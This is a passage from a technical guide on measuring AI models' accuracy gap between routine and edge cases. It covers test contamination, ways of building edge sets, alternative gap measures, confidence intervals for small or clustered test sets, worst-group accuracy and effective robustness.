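A model that scores lower on altered copies of test questions than on the originals may reason badly, or it may have memorised the originals. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as the ability to reproduce previously seen text almost exactly. This typically works only when the wording stays close to the original, so memorised answers raise the score on the originals but not on the copies.

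This matters for the coverage gap because the original items often serve as the routine set. Suppose System A scores 96% on its routine cases but 90% on fresh copies that are no harder. Six points of its 18-point gap then come from inflated routine accuracy, and users would experience a gap of 12 points. Copies with new names and numbers are still routine cases, so they are better for checking routine accuracy than for measuring edge accuracy.

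Even a small amount of leakage may affect a test. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers added the MATH test set to the training data of small models. A single copy was enough to push the models' prediction error on that text below the floor the researchers call irreducible. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the effect may differ in larger ones.

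*MATH-Perturb* shows a clear case of a drop in accuracy caused by familiarity with the original problems. Of its 279 originals, 164 come from the part of MATH that developers may train on, and the other 115 come from the test part. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the training originals but only 5.2% of the test originals. On the simple copies of each group, it scored 7.3% and 7.8%, respectively. A small edit removed the model's advantage on problems it could have trained on. The effect was milder for Llama-3.1-8B, whose score fell from 45.1% on the training originals to 35.4% on their simple copies, but rose slightly on the test problems, from 24.4% to 26.1%.

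Evaluators usually can't split a test set this way, because they don't know what a model trained on. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used control benchmarks instead. For each problem, a language model wrote a template, a generator of valid values and a program that computes the answer. The researchers used the program only if it reproduced the original answer. Experts then independently solved 220 of the competition-level items and accepted all of them. The researchers gave the originals and the generated copies to 16 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

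| Benchmark | Type of problem | Originals | Copies | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Easy, widely circulated | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | Hard, little circulated | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | Hard, circulated for a shorter time | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | Hard, circulated for longer | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

Accuracy on Beyond-AIME did not fall when its problems were rewritten, which is evidence that rewriting does not itself make problems harder. GSM8K has circulated for years, but these models can solve its problems without having seen them. Only the problems that are both hard and well known became much more difficult when rewritten. The drop was also twice as large for the older AIME, and it stayed about twice as large when two other models did the rewriting.

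I think this is strong evidence of familiarity, though the comparison uses 30 problems from each year. Competition authors also choose numbers that allow neat solutions, and changing them could spoil those solutions more in one competition than in another. Cheng and colleagues suggest copying a problem set published after all the models finished training as a better test. If familiarity is the cause, the copies should be no harder than the originals.

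The effect on rankings was large. MiniMax M2 lost 29.0 points on AIME 2024, and GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth.

The same error can also involve both memorisation and weak reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12 to the hard version of the seating problem because it treated the new condition as the old one. It got 10 of 20 attempts wrong, about three of them for this reason. Huang and colleagues count this as memorising a technique and applying it without checking whether it fits. They attribute 40% of o1-mini's errors on the hard copies to this, and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but they read only 20 error cases.

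A simpler sign that a model has seen the original problem is that it gives the original's answer to a changed version. Zhao and colleagues also found this on some reversed problems. The sign is only suggestive, because a model that skims the question could make the same mistake without having seen the original.

### Fresh collection from another time or place

An evaluator can also collect new items instead of editing old ones. The evaluator documents how the original set was built, repeats each step at a later date or in another place, labels the new items using the original instructions, and scores the model on both sets. The second hospital's X-rays are a test set of this kind.

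For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues created new test sets for two image benchmarks, following the original process as closely as they could. The new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, became known as ImageNetV2. Accuracy dropped significantly on the new images, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the newer, more accurate models lost less than the older ones. If years of tuning to the old test set had caused the drop, one would expect the newer models to lose more, since there had been more opportunity to tune them to it.

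The remaining possibility was that the new pictures were different. To make the two sets comparable, Recht and colleagues had matched them on selection frequency, the share of people who agree that an image belongs to its category, and reported that the averages were the same. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) showed that this matching can itself introduce a bias, because a few people's votes give only a rough measure of an image's true selection frequency. The paper attributed much of the drop to this bias.

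A hypothetical example shows how the bias arises. Suppose there are two kinds of image, clear ones that 90% of people would accept and ambiguous ones that 60% would accept. Ten people vote on each image, and the evaluator takes images with exactly eight votes from both the old source and the new one. The chance of eight votes is

$$\binom{10}{8} \times 0.9^8 \times 0.1^2 = 19.4\%$$

for a clear image and 12.1% for an ambiguous one. If 80% of the old source's images are clear, then so are 86% of its images with eight votes. If only 40% of the new source's images are clear, the figure is 52%. The two sets look perfectly matched, with eight votes out of ten for every image, but the new one has far more ambiguous pictures.

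A model that gets 95% of clear images and 65% of ambiguous ones right would score about 91% on the old set and 80.5% on the new one. The gap is more than ten points, even though the model's accuracy on each kind of image is the same in both sets.

More votes per image would shrink the error. The evaluator could also use one group of voters to choose the images and another to measure how clear they are. In the example, the second group would accept about 86% of the old images on average and 75% of the new ones, which would expose the mismatch.

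The general weakness of collecting a fresh test set is that any difference in how it is collected affects the score gap between the old and new sets. A new exam may also be harder than last year's. The 16 models in *VeRA* scored 5.25 points lower on the original AIME 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, but on altered copies they scored 1.88 points higher on 2025. The 2025 exam may therefore have seemed harder mostly because the models were familiar with the older one, though with 30 problems a year this is far from certain.

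### Keeping the items that models fail

An evaluator can build a hard test by gathering a large pool of items, running a model on all of them, deleting the ones it gets right, and checking the rest. The evaluator then tests other models on the remaining items.

ImageNet-A is an early example. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes how researchers collected photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran them through ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They deleted every image that it classified correctly or for which it gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 (11%) remained. After people removed pictures with several objects, the final set contained 7,500 images in 200 categories, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021).

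The filter keeps only images that ResNet-50 misclassifies, which guarantees that model a very low score and makes its gap on this set uninformative. The results for other models are more useful. Models that weren't used in the selection also reliably misclassified these images, so something about the images must be difficult. That difficulty needn't be rarity, though, since an ordinary photo of a dragonfly on a leaf would stay in the set if ResNet-50 misclassified it.

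Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a test set built from items a model failed once may be no harder for it than the rest. For example, a model with a 90% chance of getting each of 1,000 items right will fail about 100 of them on one attempt. If an evaluator keeps those 100 as a "hard set" and runs the model again, it will score about 90%. A model that always got the same 900 right and the same 100 wrong would score zero on the second attempt.

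Real models fall somewhere in between. If the chance of a right answer to item $i$ is $p_i$, the expected accuracy on the failed items at the second attempt is

$$\frac{\sum p_i (1 - p_i)}{\sum (1 - p_i)}$$

The denominator is the expected number of failures, and the numerator is the expected number of those failures that the model gets right on the retest. Suppose the model can never solve 50 of the items and gets each of the other 950 right 94.7% of the time. It again fails about 100 items, 50 from each group, but gets about 47% of them right on the retest. So rerunning the failed items, which takes little compute, lets the evaluator estimate how many of the failures were bad luck.

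Rewriting a test set to make it harder can have the opposite effect. When Cheng and colleagues tried to produce harder versions of the olympiad problems in AMO-Bench, which its makers had filtered to challenge strong models, average accuracy rose from 31.8% to 44.6%. One explanation they give is that when problems are picked for being exceptionally hard, their replacements tend to be less hard. The pipeline also required answers that a program could compute and another model could check, which would have excluded some of the hardest problems.

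Building a test set from the items a model fails also collects faulty items. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have a wrong recorded answer that the model never gives, and the model gets 90% of the other 980 right. It then appears to fail 118 items, of which 17% are faulty, compared with 2% in the original pool. The faulty share can be much higher in real sets. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that benchmark faults accounted for 63% of the error cases that experts audited across six physics benchmarks. A test set made only of those failed questions would have included many that no model could get right.

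Building a test set from one model's failures also distorts comparisons between models. If two models each score 90% on the original pool, their failures are unrelated, and they always repeat their answers, a test set made of the first model's failures gives the first model 0% and the second 90%. Using several models to choose the items and then testing different models reduces the problem, but models with similar training may still share the weaknesses of those used to choose the items.

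Keeping only successes has the reverse effect. *Reveree* (2026) tests whether models can find out how a program works from its compiled code. It took the challenges that a model had solved, renamed and paraphrased them, and ran the model again. A model that solves each challenge 90% of the time would fall from 100% to 90% even if the changes had no effect. On picoCTF, one of the two sources of challenges, the solve rate changed by at most 5 points. Since the selection alone tends to lower the solve rate, this is good evidence that the new names and wording made little difference on picoCTF.

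### Ordering cases by rarity or size

A test can also keep every item and order them by a measurable property, such as how well known a person is or how many steps a problem takes. The evaluator makes items across the whole range and reports accuracy at each level. To calculate a coverage gap, the evaluator must then choose a cut-off between routine and edge cases.

Test sets of factual questions often separate edge cases from routine ones by the popularity of the subject. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) notes that questions in common test sets are mostly about well-known subjects. The researchers therefore built PopQA from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relationship and an object. They drew facts at random for 16 relationships, such as a person's occupation, and turned them into questions with one fixed template per relationship, so that evaluators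 can compare famous and obscure subjects directly.

Popularity is only a stand-in for how often a fact appears in the training text. Few people may read about a minor official today, but his name may appear in thousands of scanned documents. Obscure subjects can also be hard to identify, for example because they share a name with someone else. When the PopQA researchers used an older set of questions about little-known subjects, they could keep only the 82% whose subject matched a single Wikidata entry. If the other 18% were unusually obscure or ambiguous, the cleaned set is easier than the original.

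For reasoning problems, the property can be depth, the number of steps in the solution. A one-step problem might say that Ann has three books and Ben has two more. A second step could add that Cara has four fewer than Ben. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn better from problems arranged from easy to hard, and found no consistent benefit. It trained small models on problems of depth 1 to 5 and tested them on depths up to 18. The table shows the results by depth for one of the models, Llama 3.2-1B, before the extra training and after training on problems in random order.

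| Depth | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 62% | 39% | 16% | 18% | 5% | 3% |
| After training | 98% | 98% | 90% | 87% | 71% | 60% | 27% |

After training, accuracy averages 96% over depths 1 to 5. The gap is 9 points if the edge set is depth 6 alone, 26 points for depths 6 to 10, and 69 points for depth 11 or more. All three test sets lie beyond the training range, so an evaluator could correctly call any of them "out of distribution". The full curve of accuracy by depth is much more informative than any one of these gaps.

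Under Golsefid's 80% rule, with accuracy at depth 1 as the baseline, the model collapses at depth 2 before training (73%) and at depth 7 after training (74%). The larger Llama 3.2-3B never collapses after training and still scores 87% at depth 11 or more.

Deeper problems are less familiar to the trained model, but they are also harder in general. Before training, the boundary between depths 5 and 6 was arbitrary for Llama 3.2-1B, yet its average fell from 64% on depths 1 to 5 to 17% on depths 6 to 10, a gap of 47 points. Training reduced the gap to 26 points, and the trained model's score fell only from 90% to 87% across the boundary. Much of the remaining gap probably reflects difficulty, but measuring how much requires a comparison with other models or with people.

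An evaluator who reports a coverage gap should state how the edge set was built, because an 18-point gap could have any of the meanings below.

| Method | What its gap reflects | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies of routine items | Sensitivity to a particular change, plus any memorised originals | The change may add a task or make the problem harder |
| Fresh collection from another time or place | A shift in the cases, plus any difference in how people chose and labelled them | Sets that match on a noisy measure can still differ |
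| Keeping items that models fail | Weaknesses shared with the model that did the filtering | Bad luck and faulty answer keys look like hard cases |
| Ordering by rarity or size | How quickly accuracy falls along one property | The cut-off sets the size of the gap, and difficulty rises along with unfamiliarity |

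## Computing the gap and its margin of error

Suppose a competing system, System B, gets 98% of routine cases and 82% of edge cases right. Its coverage gap is 16 points, against 18 for System A. But System B's error rate is nine times as high on edge cases as on routine ones, while System A's is only five and a half times as high. Which system loses less on edge cases therefore depends on whether the loss is measured as a difference in accuracy or a ratio of error rates. Chance also affects the comparison, because the gap measured on a test with 200 edge cases can easily be several points off the true gap.

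### Four ways to express the drop

Let $r$ be routine accuracy and $e$ edge accuracy, both as fractions.

| Measure | Formula | System A | System B | Smaller drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy (the coverage gap) | $100 \times (r - e)$ | 18 points | 16 points | B |
| Ratio of accuracies | $e / r$ | 0.81 | 0.84 | B |
| Ratio of error rates | $(1 - e)/(1 - r)$ | 5.5 | 9 | A |
| Difference in log odds | $\ln\frac{r}{1-r} - \ln\frac{e}{1-e}$ | 1.91 | 2.38 | A |

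System B makes fewer errors on both kinds of case, so a buyer who only has to choose between the two systems should take B whatever the mix of cases. The four measures instead describe how much a system depends on its cases being ordinary.

The difference is the number of extra errors per 100 cases when edge cases replace routine ones. A clinic that expects 100 unusual patients next month can plan for System A to make 18 more errors than it would on 100 ordinary patients. Of the four measures, only the difference fits directly into the formula for overall accuracy.

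Dividing edge-case accuracy by routine accuracy gives the share of routine performance that remains on edge cases. This ratio is 81% for System A, so a firm that earns a fixed fee for each correctly processed form would earn 81% as much per edge-case form as per routine form. When both accuracies are high, the ratio stays close to 100% even if the error rate is several times higher on edge cases.

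The ratio of error rates matters to people who are used to the routine rate. Someone who checks System B's work on routine cases finds one error in 50 answers and may start to skim, but on edge cases one answer in every five or six is wrong.

Log odds are harder to picture. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so System A's odds are 24 on routine cases and about 3.5 on edge cases, and the measure is the difference between their logarithms. It answers the question of how large the drop is once we allow for the limited room near 0% and 100%. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, give a useful approximation: if something shifts a model's log odds by a small amount $\eta$, its accuracy $s$ changes by about

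$$\eta \times s(1-s)$$

The factor $s(1-s)$ is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.038 at 96%, so the same small change in log odds moves accuracy more than six times as far for a system at 50% as for System A. If System B had lost as much as System A in log odds, it would have scored 88% on edge cases instead of 82%. Effective robustness also adjusts for routine accuracy, but it does so using other models' results. A system with no errors has infinite log odds, so Zhang and colleagues add 0.5 to both the number of right answers and the number of wrong answers before dividing.

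The measures can also differ on whether a system has improved. In the experiment by Mordig and colleagues with problems of increasing depth, training narrowed Llama 3.2-1B's gap from 47 to 26 points. The other measures, calculated from the same accuracies, give mixed results.

| Model | Depths 1–5 | Depths 6–10 | Difference | Ratio of accuracies | Ratio of error rates | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
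| Llama 3.2-1B, before | 63.6% | 16.6% | 47.0 | 0.26 | 2.3 | 2.17 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, after | 96.2% | 70.2% | 26.0 | 0.73 | 7.8 | 2.37 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before | 82.8% | 61.8% | 21.0 | 0.75 | 2.2 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, after | 99.0% | 95.2% | 3.8 | 0.96 | 4.8 | 1.61 |

For both models, the first two measures improved and the last two got worse. Training removed a larger fraction of the errors on shallow problems than on deeper ones, so the ratio of error rates rose even though accuracy on deeper problems improved by more points. A report on the larger model could truthfully say either that training closed most of the gap or that it doubled the relative risk of error on deeper problems. The second claim is less reliable because it depends on an error rate of about 1% calculated from rounded accuracies.

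An evaluator should choose the headline measure before seeing the results and publish the four counts behind it (right and wrong answers on each set). Readers can calculate all the other measures from those counts.

### The interval around 18 points

System A's edge accuracy comes from 200 cases, and another 200 from the same source would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies from one sample to the next. For a share $p$ of $n$ independent cases, its square, the variance, is $p(1-p)/n$. When the two test sets are independent, their variances add:

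$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{1000} + \frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{200} = 0.0000384 + 0.000858 = 0.0008964$$

The standard error is the square root, 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, so System A's gap is 18 points plus or minus 5.9, or about 12 to 24. If the evaluator repeated the measurement many times with new cases, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same calculation for two language models tested on different questions, and recommends a paired comparison when both models answer the same ones. The unpaired calculation suits System A because its routine and edge cases are separate sets.

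The edge cases contribute 96% of the variance. Another 1,000 routine cases would therefore narrow the margin only from 5.9 to 5.8 points, while another 1,000 edge cases would narrow it to 2.6. Keeping the total at 1,200 but using 385 routine and 815 edge cases would give a margin of 3.5 points.

This advice doesn't apply to the ratio of error rates, because the ratio's precision depends on the number of errors in each set. System A made 40 routine errors and 44 edge errors, so the routine set contributes slightly more than half of the uncertainty in the ratio's logarithm. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 3.7 to 8.2.

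With intervals this wide, the disagreement between the measures about Systems A and B may not matter. If the evaluator tested System B on separate sets of the same sizes, the two systems' gaps differ by 2 points with a margin of error of 8 points, and System B's error ratio of 9 could be anywhere from 5.3 to 15.2, so the data don't establish either measure's ranking.

When edge cases are scarce, the evaluator can ask the system each question several times and use the average score per question. In Miller's example, where question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of answers reduces it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. (Whether the system is right every time is a separate matter, which pass^k measures.)

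Whether the interval should allow for the choice of questions depends on which kind of accuracy is being measured. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If System A always gives the same answer to the same case, its gap on these 1,200 cases is exactly 18 points, with no margin of error. The interval from 12 to 24 points is for the gap in the wider population. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

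Most users care about the wider population of cases, since their own won't be in the test. The formula for the margin of error assumes the test cases are a random sample from that population, but edge sets often aren't. If an evaluator kept only the items that some model got wrong, the formula still produces an interval, but it's hard to say what population the interval describes.

NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with each system's ability. On GPQA-Diamond, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. It requires more assumptions, but the evaluator can check some of them against the data.

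### Small test sets

The calculation above uses the normal approximation, which treats the average of many independent results as following a bell curve. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that evaluators should avoid this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Edge sets are often that small, and so are many specialised benchmarks. When they wrote, FrontierMath had around 300 problems in 23 categories, with fewer than three problems in some categories.

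To see what goes wrong, suppose a system gets 19 of 20 edge cases right. The normal approximation gives an interval from 85% to 105%. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values:

$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of right answers out of $n$, and $z$ is 1.96. The result is 76% to 99%, which puts the lower limit much further down.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. The bootstrap, which resamples the test results many times to see how the average varies, did not fix the problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports similar results. In its simulations, bootstrap intervals contained the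 true value 69% of the time with 15 right-or-wrong items and 91% with 100, while Wilson intervals stayed close to 95% throughout. The bootstrap did better on real evaluation data, at 86% with 15 items. The problem is especially bad when accuracy is near 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the true accuracy was 95%, bootstrap intervals rarely contained it as often as their stated rate.

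Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Miller relies on the central limit theorem for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works for thousands. But they argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and that the better methods take no extra effort. The choice makes almost no difference to the interval for System A's gap, which is 12.6 to 24.3 points with a version of the Wilson method for differences and 12.1 to 23.9 with the theorem.

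Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for comparing two accuracies. The evaluator draws many plausible values of each accuracy from a beta distribution (a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape is set here by the numbers of right and wrong answers), subtracts them in pairs and takes the middle 95% of the differences. Their main simulations gave this method some advantage, because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they tried other distributions, it still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation.

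The normal approximation fails completely when a system makes no errors. The estimated variance is then zero, so the interval has no width, which would mean that a system with 20 right answers out of 20 is certainly perfect. A simple replacement is the rule of three. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $f$ gives

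$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any failure rate up to this limit would produce a clean result at least one time in twenty. A perfect score on 200 edge cases is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, and a perfect score on 30 with a rate of up to about 10%. Someone who wants to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases needs about 3,000 cases without a failure, and the same arithmetic explains the huge mileage needed to prove a driverless car safe. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$.

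### Cases that share a source

The formulas so far are valid only for independent cases, and the cases in many edge sets are related. Ten altered copies of one problem share most of their difficulty, so a system that fails the first will probably fail several others. Questions about the same passage, or X-rays of the same patient, are related in the same way. Miller found that standard errors that allow for this were 3.05 times as large as ones that don't on DROP, where many questions share a passage. They were 1.88 times as large on MGSM, where each question appears in several languages, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

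The size of the effect depends on the number of cases per source, $m$, and on the intraclass correlation $\rho$, roughly the share of the variation in scores that lies between sources. If $\rho$ is 0, cases from one source are no more alike than any others, and if it is 1, they all give the same result. The variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on GSM-Symbolic, the set of arithmetic problems made from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The pilot estimate of $\rho$ was 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, a typical value was only 0.03, so two tasks from one repository have much less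 in common than two problems from one template.

Suppose System A's 200 edge cases are ten copies each of 20 templates. With $\rho$ at 0.74, the design effect is 7.7, and the 200 cases contain about as much information as 26 independent ones. The interval for the gap widens to between 2 and 34 points. With $\rho$ at 0.03, it would be about 11 to 25 points. Qiu averaged 16 attempts at each problem, and a test with one attempt would have a somewhat lower $\rho$ because chance adds variation within each template. If System A had no failures on these 200 cases, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 11% with $\rho$ at 0.74, instead of the 1.5% for 200 independent cases.

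An evaluator would normally estimate this effect from the test results, such as by resampling whole sources. This fails when there are too few sources. With 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories, Qiu's intervals from resampling whole repositories contained the target score only 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. Estimating $\rho$ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval to match raised the rate to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated tests. So an evaluator with few sources should look for earlier results on similar cases, including public results from other systems.

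Test results can also be grouped at several levels. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes a simulated test of agents that operate software, in which each scenario contains several configurations and each configuration is run repeatedly. Intervals from resampling only the repeated runs contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised this to 56%, and adding scenarios raised it to 95%.

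Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question aren't independent. It cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to System A, the margin of error should have been about 10 to 15 points instead of 5.9.

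### Answers lost and answers gained

When the edge set consists of altered copies, the gap is $100 \times (b - c)/n$, where the system loses $b$ of the $n$ items after the alteration and gains $c$. Its standard error, in points, is

$$\frac{100}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Pairing usually narrows the margin of error, because an item's difficulty affects both versions. If System A loses 36 of 200 items and gains none, the margin around its 18-point gap is 5.3 points, compared with 6.4 for two unrelated sets of 200. If it loses 44 and gains 8, the gap is still 18 points but the margin is 6.6, so pairing doesn't help. This is because all 8 items that System A originally got wrong became right, the opposite of what shared difficulty would produce.

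If a system loses ten items and gains ten, the gap is zero, even though 20 of 200 answers have changed and ten people who would have received a right answer now get a wrong one. The evaluator should therefore publish both $b$ and $c$ with the gap.

Some answers would change on a second attempt even without an alteration, so the evaluator needs to run the originals twice and count the changes between the two runs. If 18 of 200 answers change between those runs, then 20 changes after an alteration are little evidence that the alteration had an effect.

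Zhang and colleagues applied both ideas in a July 2026 study. They placed about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of meaningless made-up words before questions from four benchmarks and compared eight models' accuracy with and without the added text. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts. The researchers calculated the change in accuracy on each question, then averaged the sizes of these changes, ignoring direction. They also averaged the drop across the tenth of questions where accuracy fell most. These are the results for five of the models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

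| Model | Accuracy without the text | Change in overall accuracy | Average size of change per question | Drop on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, but it fell almost 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions and rose enough on the rest to offset the loss. The last two columns already exclude an estimate of chance variation, which the researchers got by comparing each model with itself, drawing both sets of answers from those it gave without the text. For GPT-5.5, the drop on the worst-affected tenth was 20.6 points before this correction, and comparing the model with itself produced a drop of 10.6 points.

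The remaining effect is probably real. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's answers into two random halves, the changes in one half predicted those in the other, with an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. Between different models, the average correlation was zero, so an evaluator can't find the questions where one model is vulnerable by testing another.

However, the models were tested with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, which put them at a disadvantage. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its drop on the worst tenth shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Overall accuracy was not always stable either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Few users begin a request with pages of gibberish, but random web pages, unrelated earlier questions and even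 ten tokens of made-up words also changed GPT-5.4's answers.

### The worst group

An average over all edge cases can also hide a weak group. System A's 78% could come from ten equally large groups that all score 78%, or from nine that score 81% and one that scores 51%. If the groups are kinds of weather and the system is a runway camera, an airport with the tenth kind of weather for half the year needs to know. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups:

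$$\min_{g} a_g$$

where $a_g$ is the accuracy in group $g$.

Worst-group accuracy calculated from a small test is nearly always too low. If System A's true accuracy is 78% in every group, the observed accuracies will still vary by chance, and the lowest will nearly always be below 78%.

| How the evaluator divides 200 edge cases | True accuracy in every group | Average worst-group accuracy observed |
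|---|---|---|
| 5 groups of 40 | 78% | about 70% |
| 10 groups of 20 | 78% | about 63% |
| 20 groups of 10 | 78% | about 52% |

With ten groups of 20, there is a 42% chance that at least one group scores 60% or less. A developer who divides the cases into smaller groups will report a lower worst-group accuracy for the same system. Comparing two systems' worst-group accuracies means little unless the groups are the same and reasonably large.

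An interval around the worst group's score helps only if it accounts for the number of groups. If ten groups each get a 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses the true score is about 40%. A common correction is to use 99.5% intervals instead, which keeps that chance at about 5%. For a group with 12 of 20 right, this widens the Wilson interval from 39–78% to 31–83%. The same problem arises when many models are compared on one leaderboard. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on the same 1,497 questions and found that claims about their ranking held up only with both paired analysis and a correction for multiple comparisons.

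A better remedy is to choose the worst group with one set of results and measure it with another. Zhang and colleagues used half of each model's answers to pick the worst-affected tenth of questions and the other half to measure the drop. GPT-5.5's drop on MMLU-Pro was 12.0 points, close to the 10.0 from their main correction and far below the raw 20.6. For System A, the evaluator could collect 100 new cases from the group that scored 60%. If the group's true accuracy is 78%, the new score will probably be within 8 points of that, and the evaluator can conclude that the first result was mostly bad luck.

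## What gap to expect, and how to compare models

System A's gap of 18 points could be a good result or a poor one. If similar systems lose 25 points on the same edge cases, System A handles them unusually well. If people also lose 18 points, the gap may be mostly due to the cases being harder rather than rare. An evaluator needs a baseline to tell these possibilities apart, and the most common one is other models' accuracy on the same two test sets.

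### Effective robustness

Models that do better on routine cases usually do better on edge cases too, so high edge accuracy doesn't prove that a model is especially good at unusual cases. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate this with two models. One scores 80% on a standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The 90% model is a point ahead on the shifted set, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with 5 for the 80% model, and Taori and colleagues would call the 80% model more robust.

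Their measure, effective robustness, is a model's edge accuracy minus the edge accuracy that its routine accuracy would lead one to expect:

$$\rho = e - \beta(r)$$

Here $r$ is routine accuracy, $e$ is edge accuracy, and $\beta(r)$ is the expected edge accuracy for a model with routine accuracy $r$. To find $\beta$, the evaluator fits a line to many models:

1. Choose reference models that nobody has specially adapted to unusual cases, with a wide range of routine accuracies. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and fitted the line to the 78 standard ones.
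2. Test every reference model on both sets, with the same scoring rule.
3. Convert each accuracy to log odds, because a straight line fits these much better than it fits the raw percentages.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts edge log odds from routine log odds.
5. Put the routine accuracy of the model in question into the line, convert the result back to a percentage, and subtract it from the model's actual edge accuracy.

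Suppose an evaluator does this with System A's two test sets and gets the line

$$\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} = 0.9 \times \ln\frac{r}{1-r} - 1.92$$

System A's 96% accuracy is equivalent to odds of 24 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 24 is 3.18. The line predicts log odds of $0.9 \times 3.18 - 1.92 = 0.94$, which is equivalent to odds of about 2.6 to 1, or 72% accuracy. System A scored 78%, so its effective robustness is 6 percentage points.

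| Routine accuracy | Edge accuracy predicted by the line | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 34% | 46 points |
| 90% | 51% | 39 points |
| 96% | 72% | 24 points |
| 98% | 83% | 15 points |
| 99% | 90% | 9 points |

On this line, a gap of 18 points is smaller than expected for a model at 96% and twice the expected size for a model at 99%. System B, with 98% on routine cases and 82% on unusual ones, is one point below the line despite its smaller raw gap, but it is still the better choice for a buyer. Effective robustness is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new training method helps with unusual cases specifically or just improves the model overall.

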